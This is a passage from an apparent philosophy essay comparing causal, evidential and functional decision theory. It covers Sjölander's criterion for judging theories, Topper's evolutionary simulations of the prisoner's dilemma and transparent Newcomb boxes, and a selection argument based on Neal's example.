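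Sjölander also proves a general result, assuming that agents' beliefs are correct in the respects their theory requires and that a theory affects people's welfare only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act for everyone. "Personal decision theory", under which each agent maximises what she herself would get and not a population average, does at least as well as any theory. If smoking suits 60% of people and abstaining suits 40%, CDT agents all smoke and 60% do well, while personal decision theorists all do well. But the first assumption gives each personal decision theorist perfect knowledge of what every act would bring her, so their success is unsurprising. The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor responds to the theory itself.

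Sjölander is right to demand an explicit measure, and he applies the same one to every theory. But his measure isn't neutral, because it evaluates theories by intervention, just as a CDT agent evaluates acts. An EDT agent could instead propose E(U | D = d), the average utility of people who follow theory d, which is the first standard again. So choosing between these two measures raises the same dispute between CDT and EDT, this time about whole theories rather than acts.

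The remaining standard is survival under selection. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated 10,000 agents who met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma and reproduced according to their payoffs. Players got 7 each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents followed FDT, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as CDT agents would. Before choosing, each player saw a signal of the other's type that was 90% accurate. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 per game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT went on to dominate. FDT had this advantage only if the signal was at least about 65% accurate. At 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and spread only as fast as CDT agents.

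Topper also had 3,000 agents face the transparent boxes. FDT took over quickly when the predictor was 99% accurate. With random prizes and accuracies, it did so in three of six runs. He included no EDT agents in either test.

He concludes from the prisoner's dilemma that FDT never does worse than CDT, but this depends on a simplification he partly acknowledges. His FDT agents treat their choices as linked only when they have received the same signal, even if they are certain that everyone around them follows FDT. Suppose the signals carry no information, 99% of the population follow FDT, and the FDT agents recognise that they all reason alike. They cooperate and average 6.94, while CDT agents average 9.94 and multiply. Dai raised the same problem for UDT, with different payoffs. CDT agents would keep spreading until FDT agents made up only half of the population, when FDT agents would no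 longer gain by cooperating.

Selection has mixed results in Neal's example too. Suppose children inherit both their parent's category and her decision theory, parents have children in proportion to their winnings, and the predictor never revises his forecasts. EDT agents start as 15% of the population. Members of the smaller category win about seven times as much on average as members of the larger one, so the smaller category soon takes over, and the EDT share rises to nearly 55%. Within that category, however, CDT agents win $1,001,000 and EDT agents win $1,000,000. After ten generations selection appears to favour EDT, but after ten thousand almost everyone follows CDT.
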